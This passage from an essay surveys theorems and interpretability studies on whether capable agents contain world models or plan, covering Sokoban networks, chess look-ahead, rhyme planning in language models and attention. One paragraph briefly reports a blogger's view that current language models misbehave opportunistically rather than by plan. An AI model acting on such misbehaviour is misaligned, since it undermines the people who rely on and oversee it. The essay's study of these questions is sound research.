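Conant and Ashby's mathematics also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it never has to infer it. Wentworth instead gives the regulator data, X, from which it can infer the state only imperfectly, and judges it by expected utility (the average value of the outcomes) rather than entropy. An optimal regulator with no needless variation in its choices then acts exactly as if it had calculated the probability of each state from X and ignored everything else in X. But it could do this by following a rule that maps data directly to actions, without calculating any probabilities.

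Wentworth splits the information into two rounds to force the regulator to hold the probabilities. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M and loses access to X. It then receives Y, which determines its task, and has to act using only M and Y.

Suppose X is a weather forecast and Y is the offer of a bet on rain. If the bet is always at even odds, the regulator only has to store whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds can vary, forecasts of 30% and 40% need different summaries, because a bet that breaks even at 35% is worth taking after one forecast but not after the other. The exact probability of rain must therefore be recoverable from M. If the regulator also has to keep M as small as possible, it will leave out everything else in the forecast, such as its wording.

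Wentworth proves the general version for a regulator that decides optimally, gets its information in two rounds and stores as little as possible from the first. The regulator must also face tasks varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states changes the best action in at least one task. The stored information, M, then matches the probabilities of the system's possible states given the first round of information, X.

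Readers applied this to neural networks, with the training data as X, the weights as M and each new input as Y. The weights should then hold a model of the world. One of these readers objected that training examples may not be varied enough to make every difference matter. Trained networks also aren't perfectly optimal, and they aren't guaranteed to store as little as possible.

Unlike the original theorem, the repaired one concerns something inside the regulator. But M covers only what state the system is likely to be in. It includes the effects of actions only if the regulator is uncertain about them, and the regulator could still use a stored list to get from M and Y to an action.

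### Beliefs for a thermostat and a doorstop

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem differently, by dropping the requirement that a regulator be optimal. An observer chooses a set of good conditions, and the system is a good regulator if there are starting points from which these conditions will always hold. The conditions can concern the environment, the system itself or both, so the definition covers an animal that regulates its own temperature as well as a thermostat that regulates a room.

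For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off when it reads 21 degrees, turns it on when it reads 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, its temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and back to 19, and then the cycle repeats. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off.

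These beliefs change as they should. With the heater on, a room at 19 or 20 degrees will next be at 20 or 21. If the thermostat then reads 21, it turns the heater off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", is true but less exact than the reading. Virgo and colleagues allow a system to lose information in this way, as long as its new belief includes every state that is possible given its earlier belief and the reading.

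An observer can provably attribute beliefs of this kind to every good regulator. The beliefs always imply that the goal is satisfied, and they concern the environment even if the system is regulating itself. The proof needs none of the extra assumptions that earlier versions relied on, but the result is so general that it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so it always "believes" the same thing, that the world is in one of the states from which the door will stay open.

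Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the doorstop's model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as clues come in. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since its beliefs only switch between two possibilities. But they don't yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is. They also say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, because the observer chooses the system's boundary, its goal and how it is supposed to achieve that goal. So their theorem doesn't separate systems with models from systems without them. At most, it could lead to a ranking of systems by how much their attributed beliefs depend on what happens to them.

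### Agents that can reach many goals

Keeping a room within a few degrees of a set temperature is a single task. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what a system must have learned if it can reach many different goals in the same environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with some probability P. These transition probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

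A simple goal specifies a set of desired states or actions and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals require several of these sub-goals in order. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, looking for the engineer is the better option.

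The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which turns a goal and the history so far into an action. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would reach a goal with probability 0.8, the agent must reach it with probability at least 0.72. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent makes no random choices, but they assume nothing about its architecture, its training or whether its preferences are consistent.

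Their theorem is that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A full set of these estimates is a world model, because anyone who has it can simulate what will happen under any plan.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof is a procedure for querying the agent by giving it goals. Suppose one square of the parcel cart's floor is wet. On that square, the command "east" moves the cart to the next square with an unknown probability P, and otherwise its wheels slip and it stays put. An experimenter gives the cart a goal that involves ten tries at leaving the wet square and can be met in either of two ways. The cart can open with the command "east" and then succeed at most k times, or open with "north" and then succeed more than k times. It can take any amount of time to return to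 the wet square between tries.

The opening command shows which half of the goal the agent has chosen. Nothing it does later can change its chance of success on a try, so the better choice depends only on P. If P is 0.7, the probabilities near the switch are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

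A perfect agent opens with "north" for every k up to 6 and with "east" from 7 on. The experimenter sees the switch at 7, divides 7 by the ten tries and gets 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two chances are fairly close. With a failure rate of one half, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

Ten tries correspond to a goal depth of 21, since the goal includes the opening command and two sub-goals for each try (giving the command on the wet square, then getting the required result). More tries make the estimate more precise. For P = 0.5, the theorem limits the error as follows:

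| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At depth 2, the limit is useless, because always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. At depth 501, even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of reaching its goals reveals P to within 0.10. So an agent can do badly and still have to encode a great deal about its environment if its goals are long enough.

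Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 501 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.007, roughly two-thirds of P. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect performance or limited goals need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy. Richens and colleagues' procedure infers the third element, the environment, from the policy and the goals. The experimenter already knows which goals the agent received, so they don't need to be inferred.

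The result therefore differs from one that merely attributes beliefs to a system. Savage's theorem in decision theory, for example, assigns beliefs and a utility function to anyone whose preferences are consistent enough. An observer may be able to do the same for a policy that picks every action at random, although doing so takes no knowledge of the world. The estimate of P, by contrast, has to match the real floor. But if an agent is competent only by the standards of its own mistaken picture of the world, the same procedure recovers that picture.

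### Goals that end with the next step

The proof depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns an agent that chooses optimally for every goal about the next state but may fail at all longer ones. Its policy does not narrow the possible values of any single transition probability.

For immediate goals, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is. "East" may be the best command because it works 90% of the time, or because it works 10% of the time and every other command does worse. To prove the theorem, Richens and colleagues use an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1. The choices do reveal that no other action is more likely to succeed than the chosen one,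 but this ranking isn't enough to simulate the environment.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They generated the transition probabilities at random, and each action in a given state could lead to at most five states. The agents learned from records of 500 to 10,000 random steps.

At every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and worked better on agents with more training. With the goal depth set to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 after 500 steps of training and 0.034 after 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced these errors only slightly, to 0.155 and 0.031, probably because the remaining errors were in what the agents had learned, which greater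 depth can't correct.

All of these agents planned with explicit models, which the procedure couldn't access. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an experimenter can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, even when the agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random and seldom see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

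If the agent chooses at random, the experimenter looks at which opening command is more likely. This method works only for a failure rate below one half. An agent that always tosses a coin between the two halves of the goal succeeds half the time, which is at least half of the best possible chance, yet the experimenter learns nothing from its choices. At lower failure rates, the agent must favour the better option whenever the gap between the two is large enough. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's formula limits the error to 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 501, compared with 0.11 and 0.03 for an agent that makes no random choices.

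Suppose the states are hidden because all the cart's sensors have failed, so every square looks the same. If the cart gives commands at random, it will still eventually reach the wet square and make its ten tries. As long as its opening command was the right one, it can do this as well as any other cart, without ever detecting where it is or whether it has succeeded. That opening command depends on P, so an experimenter can recover P even from this cart's policy.

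This works because the experimenter states the goals in terms of the true squares and sets no time limit. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an optimal agent that sees the same thing everywhere wouldn't need to know P. A penalty for delay might also make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be the best way back to the wet square. The extension therefore covers agents with poor senses only if their goals aren't limited to what they can sense.

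Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals that the agent must be good at. "At most seven successes in ten tries" stands for a long list of sequences, one for each order in which the successes and failures could come. The complete either-or goal contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences for ten tries and over 33 million for 25.

Cifuentes's simpler goals contain only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the chance of success on a single try, P, is 0.3. The chance of failing three times in a row is then 0.34, and the chance of failing four times in a row is 0.24. A perfect agent will therefore choose three failures over one success, but will switch to one success when the alternative is four failures. These two choices place P between 0.28 and 0.32. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n. The result requires that the agent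 not choose at random and, if it is imperfect, that its failure rate be below one half, though Cifuentes thinks this second condition only simplifies the proof.

### Changing the environment as well as the goal

In all these results, the goal varies while the environment stays the same. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about changes to the environment. An agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which is a model of what influences what.

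Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose the door on the cart's floor has a lamp above it, and the lamp and the lock always switch together. The lamp might control the lock, or the lock might control the lamp. As long as nobody interferes, an agent can plan well if it knows how likely each combination of lamp and lock is after each action, and those probabilities usually fit both explanations. If someone unscrews the lamp, the agent needs to know which explanation is right.

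The test in *Discovering Agents* also changes the environment, by altering the effects of a system's actions. To pass that test for a wide enough range of changes, a system would have to contain causal information that a goal-conditioned policy can lack. The mouse on ice had to adapt to only two changes, which is much weaker evidence that it contains such information.

### What does it mean to contain a model?

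Richens and colleagues count an agent as containing a world model if its policy determines one. Their theorem, like Nayebi's, therefore also applies to a good enough lookup table, which in their setting needs a row for every combination of goal and history.

In the wet square example, the table has one row for each k from 0 to 10, and its opening commands are "north" seven times and then "east" four times. Together, those eleven entries clumsily encode the number 0.7. Anyone who knows how to read them can predict what the command will do, so the table does contain information about the effects of its actions. But the system never uses the entries that way. When it receives the goal with k = 7, it looks up one row and outputs "east" without using the other ten.

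Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

Like Block's machine, the table is so large that it is an unlikely explanation of any real system. Even if each goal contains at most two sequences, Cifuentes's formula gives roughly 10³³⁷ goals of depth ten for a floor with fourteen squares and four moves. The transition probabilities for the same floor take only 14 × 4 × 14 = 784 numbers. A system of realistic size that does well on most of these goals must compute its answers from something far shorter than the table, and those 784 numbers plus a planning routine would be enough. Altair leaves open whether every short program of this kind must contain a planner.

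### Narrow and general competence

The theorems support a distinction between systems that are good only at immediate outcomes and systems that are good at a wide range of long goals. The behavior of a policy with a low failure rate on deep goals must determine the probabilities of all the common transitions, whereas a policy can be perfect for the next step without determining any. Once the states, actions and goals are specified, this doesn't depend on the observer, because two experimenters who query the same policy will get the same estimates and can compare them with the environment. The distinction is a matter of degree, since the required accuracy rises with goal depth and falls as the failure rate rises.

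The theorems don't contradict Brooks if he meant that a system can do without explicit representations, because the information could be spread across the whole policy. But if he meant that sensing can replace knowledge of how the world responds, he is wrong about agents that have to do well on long goals from the first attempt. The cart must choose its first command before it has tried to leave the wet square, and it can't sense how often its wheels will slip. A cart new to the floor could learn this by practising, but it would meet the theorem's conditions only after it had learned.

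Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". A method is model-free if it trains a policy without explicitly learning to predict the environment. Such methods are appealing partly because accurate models are hard to learn, but the theorem implies that an agent trained successfully this way has still learned a model. If an environment is too complicated to model, no method can guarantee a low failure rate on long goals. The researchers also see a use for this in AI safety, since people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans in environments they don't understand.

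The theorems give no basis for distinguishing a planner from a table with the same policy. The two differ when the stored information has to change, as the cart's map and its stored table did when the door shut. An experimenter with access to a system's internals could test for this difference by changing one piece of stored information and checking whether the system's choices for many goals change together.

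## Do networks trained only to map inputs to actions learn to plan?

An engineer wrote controller C's map and search routine, but model-free training supplies neither. It adjusts a network's weights so that its actions earn more reward, without specifying how the network should choose them. If such a network learns to plan, selection for behaviour has produced agent-like structure that nobody designed, as Garrabrant's conjecture would suggest. Since a lookup table could have the same policy, researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it plans.

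Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

### A network that behaves like a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. They did not write the rules of Sokoban or a search routine into it. Their design, DRC, keeps a grid of numbers in memory that matches the puzzle's grid. Three layers update these numbers in turn, combining the numbers at each square with those at neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick".

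DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while a rival network whose design mirrors a planning algorithm solved 56%. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%. Guez and colleagues also made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which improved its results on a harder set by about 5%. A purely reactive system would gain nothing from this, since it would respond to the same board in the same way each time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit of extra time appears within the first 70 million steps of training, then grows for hard levels and shrinks for medium ones.

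The network can't be using a table of whole boards, because even without inner walls, an 8 by 8 board has over 17 trillion arrangements of a player, four boxes and four targets on separate squares. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same results. Guez and colleagues deliberately left that possibility open. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge by behaviour, whereas Block would have wanted to know how the network did it.

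### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a simple calculation trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain the information. But the probe might be computing the answer itself from a copy of the input, so researchers compare it with a probe that sees only the input. The network also might not use the information, in which case changing it wouldn't change what the network does.

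Experimenters can test whether a network uses a supposed plan by intervening on the activations that appear to encode it. If they overwrite the plan with a different one and the network carries out the new plan, those activations were guiding its behaviour.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both with a DRC network. They count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They thought the network might store its plans as something like arrows on the board. For each square, one arrow shows the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, and another shows the direction from which the player will next step onto it. If the player will never do one of these things, "never" takes the place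 of that arrow. The experimenters could fill in the correct values only after the network had finished the level.

Each layer stores 32 numbers per square. The smallest probes used only those 32 numbers to score five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), which takes 160 weights. They did far better than probes given only the board. Including the numbers from the eight surrounding squares helped little, so the network seems to store the answer for each square at that square.

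The arrows formed routes from boxes to targets, often with small mistakes such as a missing arrow. Several routes grew at once from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. When the network had to stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra ticks, the arrows better predicted what it would later do.

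Bush and colleagues also changed the board partway through, like the door being shut on the parcel cart. When a new wall blocked a route, the arrows changed to show a detour. Controller B finds a detour only by driving along it, whereas the network's arrows mark the route in advance. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the network sometimes kept the old one. Bush and colleagues suspect that it treats some routes as finished and stops searching. The network also drew routes on boards with no player, although in some of these levels the plan later vanished for reasons the researchers can't explain.

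### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the arrows guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels, the player could take either route to the boxes. In others, it could push the last box to a target along either route. Without intervention, the network took the shorter route.

A trained probe has a set of 32 weights for each answer. Adding these weights to the activations at a square pushes the network toward representing that answer there. The experimenters added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random numbers of similar size.

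| Layer changed | Long walk: probe's weights | Long walk: random numbers | Long push: probe's weights | Long push: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each percentage covers 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Random numbers had the same effect much less often. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network's other arrows also changed to fit the longer route. This suggests that the intervention changed a plan and not just the next move.

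The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It comes mostly from levels that the experimenters designed to make the arrows easy to follow, and a change of route could be one rule of thumb overriding another. Settling this requires knowing how the network produces the arrows.

### How the network extends and abandons routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. Of these, 59 directly mark where a box or the player will move, so the researchers could read the network's plans without probes. Some of the 59 hold pushes that are still far off. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, one of these long-term channels stores the second push until the first is over.

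When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 channels had retained from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, which reduced it by 41.3%.

Changing the channels for the player's movements made the network take a different action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when using a probe that predicted the same movements. The probe had also given weight to channels that only happened to vary with the plan. The channels' score is fairly low because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. For box movements, the gap was smaller, 86.3% against 82.5%.

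A plan begins when the network marks squares next to boxes and targets. The network then extends routes from these squares, using small blocks of weights that it applies at every square. If the channel for "push right" is active at one square, these weights activate it at the next square to the right. Other weights extend routes backward from the targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

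These weights amount to part of a world model, since they encode where a box will be after a push. Walls contribute negative numbers, which stop a route from passing through them. The same weights carry the negative numbers back along the route, erasing its last few squares until another route can take over. If there are two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

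In one level, the network extended a route into a wall, then pulled it back and found another way. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the route continued straight through the wall instead. They repeated this in 512 levels, in cases where a route was fading next to a square with a negative number. The change stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative numbers also have other uses in those channels. This is better evidence that the network evaluates routes than a change of route alone, because it identifies what makes the network abandon one.

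The network chooses routes by a different standard from the one its trainers used. They deducted a little reward for every step, which favours short routes, but the network has no direct measure of length in the path channels. It usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by partly drawing a route of 13 squares and another of 7, leaving two squares to fill in each, and the network chose the longer one.

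In this network, the weights that predict a push also extend the search. Training has therefore produced a planner like Flint's algorithm, without the separate search process that Wentworth's definition requires. The network can handle many arrangements of boxes and targets, but these studies don't show it planning for any other kind of goal, such as clearing boxes off the targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four other separately trained DRC networks. They still can't explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. The networks' memory is a grid that matches the board, which makes this way of planning unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they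 leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess and verse

A network that runs only once per position, like the AlphaGo policy network that Orseau and colleagues called reactive, might still look ahead inside that run. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of this in Leela Chess Zero's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They chose puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without considering future moves. Leela's activations represented later moves in that line. Changing the activations at the squares where those moves would land had unusually large effects on the move Leela proposed for the current position.

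Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several, as planning requires. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence that Leela does consider alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles whose solutions the network had "forgotten" and argues that learned preferences can override its look-ahead, which would mean that a system can have some of the mechanisms for planning and still not act on their output.

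The best-known example of planning in language models is rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies possible rhyming words before it writes the line that will end in one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that this work explains what happens in particular prompts, while an analysis of the weights applies to every input. Choosing a rhyme in advance is a short plan, so it is weak evidence that the model plans longer tasks, such as a week's work.

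### Good predictions without the underlying laws

A network can also predict well without learning the structure that a scientist would use to explain its success. Suppose one network predicts a planet's next position by comparing its path with thousands of earlier paths, and another uses the law of gravity. Both might predict familiar orbits equally well, but only the second uses a rule that would also help with a new task, such as calculating the force on the planet.

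*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) turns this idea into a test for foundation models, which are large networks that people adapt to many tasks. In this test, called an inductive bias probe, the experimenter first proposes a world model, including which situations count as the same state. They then train the network repeatedly on small artificial datasets that fit this world model and study how it extends each one to new cases, rather than reading its activations as the Sokoban probes did. A network that has learned the proposed world model should tend to make similar predictions for situations that count as the same state.

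For example, suppose two trips bring the parcel cart to the same square by different routes. An experimenter makes up a number for each square and trains a network on a few trips, each labelled with the number for its last square. The network should predict the same number for both trips if its world model is a map, but it may predict different numbers if it has only learned which trips look alike.

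Vafa and colleagues found networks that predicted well without having learned the underlying laws, so good predictions don't establish that a network has a world model. This doesn't conflict with the Sokoban results, which are based on the network's internals and concern a different kind of system. Vafa and colleagues' test also checks only for the world model that the experimenter proposed, so a network might fail it while using different states that serve it well enough.

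### Language models as collections of shallow circuits

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) holds that a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should affect language models more than people. The standard example of a rare task is "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. The theory is really about how far language models generalise, since Block's table has no answer for an input it doesn't list, however similar. A success with seven boxes after training on four could count for or against the theory, depending on whether the two tasks count as sufficiently similar.

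*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) tests something closer to an actual table. An N-gram rule predicts the next word from the few words before it, using counts from the training text. On a collection of simple stories, sets of these rules matched up to 79% of the top predictions of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But matching a prediction doesn't explain how the transformer made it, and any planning might matter most in the predictions the rules missed.

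*LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, gives a more detailed account. Its author had expected systems this capable to pursue goals ruthlessly, but thought that current language models didn't. The post proposes that a language model is a huge collection of circuits, small pieces of computation that share the same neurons. Each circuit takes only a few steps, and its output can serve as input to another. A quick, shallow process selects which circuits to use. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

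The evidence is informal and consists of the author's impressions of the models available in early 2026. When these language models struggled with a problem, the author often saw them try one strategy after another, and less often saw them use the details of a failure to construct a better strategy. Their misbehaviour also looked opportunistic to the author, with no larger plan behind it. Other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

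Several readers accepted the description but disputed what follows from it. One argued that people also rely mostly on shallow rules of thumb and have a limited short-term memory. Another pointed out that simple logic gates can be combined into any program, so shallow parts put almost no limit on what the whole system can compute. The author had argued that a model can pass only about ten bits from one run to the next, because each run ends by choosing a single word or part of a word. Readers replied that later runs can also use internal results from earlier ones, which carry much more information.

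The author concedes that long chains of written reasoning complicate the argument and may make it moot, because they allow many more steps in sequence.

### A lookup table that plans

The parcel cart shows how shallow steps can together produce a plan. Suppose every square of its floor can hold an arrow, and all squares use the same table. The row for a square depends on whether the square is open and which of its four neighbours already have an arrow or contain the depot, so the table has 2 × 2⁴ = 32 rows. An open square with at least one such neighbour gets an arrow pointing to one of them and keeps that arrow. Other squares stay blank. Each round applies the table once to every square, and the cart waits until its square has an arrow.

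With the door open, an arrow reaches the loading point after four rounds, and the cart follows the arrows straight to the depot. With the door shut, an arrow gets there after six rounds, and the arrows lead the cart through the gap. If the depot moves to the top left corner, it takes only one round. The 32 rows never change and would work on a floor of any size, whereas a single table for the whole cart needed 365 rows for this floor alone.

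Each round is only a lookup and can find only a depot next to the cart, but the process as a whole plans. The rows contain a simple world model, because an arrow pointing east is useful only if the command "east" moves the cart to the square on the right. The arrows trace many routes at once, and the first to reach the cart is selected, much as the Sokoban network usually selects the first route that connects a box to a target.

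A system can both plan and look things up, unless the lookup covers the whole policy, with a stored action for every history. A system that looks up each small step can plan if it stores intermediate results that represent possible future actions and builds on them. The DRC networks do this in Sokoban. Leela looks ahead in some positions, though how it compares lines of play is still unclear. For language models, the evidence of planning ahead within a single run is limited to narrow tasks such as rhyming.

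Even if the shallow-circuit picture is right about each run of a language model, the model might still plan over a long chain of reasoning. Researchers could test this much as Bush and colleagues tested the arrows, by changing an intermediate step and checking whether the later steps change to fit.

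## What does attention add to responding to inputs?

The Sokoban networks update every square of the board at every tick, whether or not anything on that square matters. This is feasible because the board is small. In a larger and busier world, a system usually has to select some information to process further and use to guide action, leaving less processing for the rest. This selection is attention. It might be something that agents have and mere algorithms lack, or it might be what happens whenever a system pursues a goal and can't deal with everything at once.

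### The many-many problem

The philosopher Wayne Wu makes the most direct argument connecting attention with agency. A reflex joins one input to one response, as when a tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick. An agent usually perceives several things and could respond to each in several ways. Wu (2011), in *Attention as Selection for Action*, imagines someone who sees a football and a basketball and can kick either one with either leg. That makes four possible actions, and the person can perform only one at a time. Wu calls this the "Many-Many Problem". To act, the person has to couple one input to one response, and Wu holds that selecting an input to guide a response is attention.

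Suppose the parcel cart senses the depot, a parcel that has fallen on the floor and a person walking past. Any of these three objects could guide any of the cart's four moves, which makes twelve possible couplings of object and move. Different objects can guide the same move. For example, the cart might go north to fetch the parcel or to get out of the person's way. If the parcel then rolls aside, only a cart that was fetching it will change course.

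Selection alone isn't enough for attention. Wu gives the example of a machine that sorts gumballs by size, which selects without attending to anything. For Wu, attention belongs to a subject who acts in light of what they want. Wu's *Experts and Deviants* compares an intention to the setting of switches on a railway, because an intention makes some couplings between input and response more likely than others. If you intend to kick a pot instead of a ball, a different input will guide your leg.

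The settings can fail, as when a driver who has decided to buy milk turns right for home out of habit, although the shop is to the left. Wu counts this as misdirected attention, so on his account a system can attend to something that doesn't serve its current goal.

This account can't provide an independent test of agency. Wu excludes the gumball sorter because it doesn't act intentionally, so we would have to know whether the cart is an agent before we could say whether it attends. But one part of the account also applies to machines. A change of goal should change which input guides which response, and an experimenter can check this without first deciding what counts as a subject. Such tests don't require a human brain either. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu points out that researchers have found visual attention in bees, which have no neocortex, by testing whether they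 respond selectively to a location.

### Skilled action without attention

Critics reply that people often act without attending, as when a party guest takes a glass of wine from a passing waiter while absorbed in conversation. Wu, in *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, answers that the guest does attend to the glass, but automatically and without noticing. Our eyes move up to three times a second, so our visual attention shifts roughly 10,000 times an hour, and we are aware of almost none of these shifts.

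Skill changes these automatic shifts. When people without medical training search an X-ray for anomalies, they look at features that stand out but have no medical importance. An anomaly draws an expert radiologist's eyes as an alarm would. Wu calls a feature of an action controlled if the agent intended it and automatic otherwise. The radiologist intends to search the image but doesn't intend each eye movement, so the same search is partly controlled and partly automatic.

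"Automatic attention" could become a name for whatever guided the action, which would make the claim that action requires attention true by definition. The philosopher Denis Buehler raises a related objection in *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'*, arguing that Wu must either deny clear cases in which something captures our attention or count many inattentive episodes as attentive.

In his more recent defence, Wu relies only on the weaker claim that selecting something to guide a response is sufficient for attending to it. Buehler disputes even this, citing an experiment by Joo and colleagues on the "attentional blink". People who watch a rapid series of images and have to report two targets often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. But when the second task was to judge which of two groups of circles had the larger average size, they were accurate. Buehler takes this as selection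 without attention. Wu replies that the experimenters excluded only focused attention, and that they say people judge average size best with their attention spread over the whole group.

Wu is right about what the experiment excluded. But the dispute over the word "attention" matters little to the difference between agents and other algorithms, because both sides agree that information about the circles guided the answer and that the instructions determined which information did so.

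### Selection by a fixed rule

In *Attention as Selection for Action: A Challenge*, Henry raises a more serious problem for Wu's account by asking whether selecting is itself an action or a reflex. If it is an action, and every action requires selection, then each selection requires an earlier one, without end. If it is a reflex, the agent has no part in it.

In an online discussion of Henry's paper, Wu answered that attention is the perceptual state that guides the response, and so is part of the action. On this account, no separate act is needed to pick out that state, because the agent's intention works by "setting the weights" between inputs and responses. Henry objects that people sometimes attend to something for its own sake. Wu doubts that such attending ever lacks an output, though the output may be only a sharper perception of the thing.

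The next question is what sets the intention. Wu's 2023 book, *Movements of the Mind*, identifies intention with the "central executive", the part of working memory that psychologists credit with directing attention. In a review of the book, Taylor warns that this can seem like putting a little person inside the head to do the directing. Intention is less mysterious in a computer, where it could be an entry in memory.

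For example, the cart could follow a fixed rule under which the depot guides its moves when the task is "deliver" and the fallen parcel guides them when the task is "tidy". A person within one square takes priority over both. The input that guides the cart can therefore change even though the rule doesn't. So if Wu's reply to Henry works for people, a fixed rule for selecting inputs doesn't show that a machine lacks attention.

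According to *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024), Wu treats action as a choice among several causally possible alternatives, but some intentional actions are causally necessitated. If a selection problem required such alternatives, no program without an element of chance could face one, which would exclude most machines. But the cart's alternatives can instead be the couplings it would make if it had a different task, and a deterministic program has many of those.

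### The attention operation in transformers

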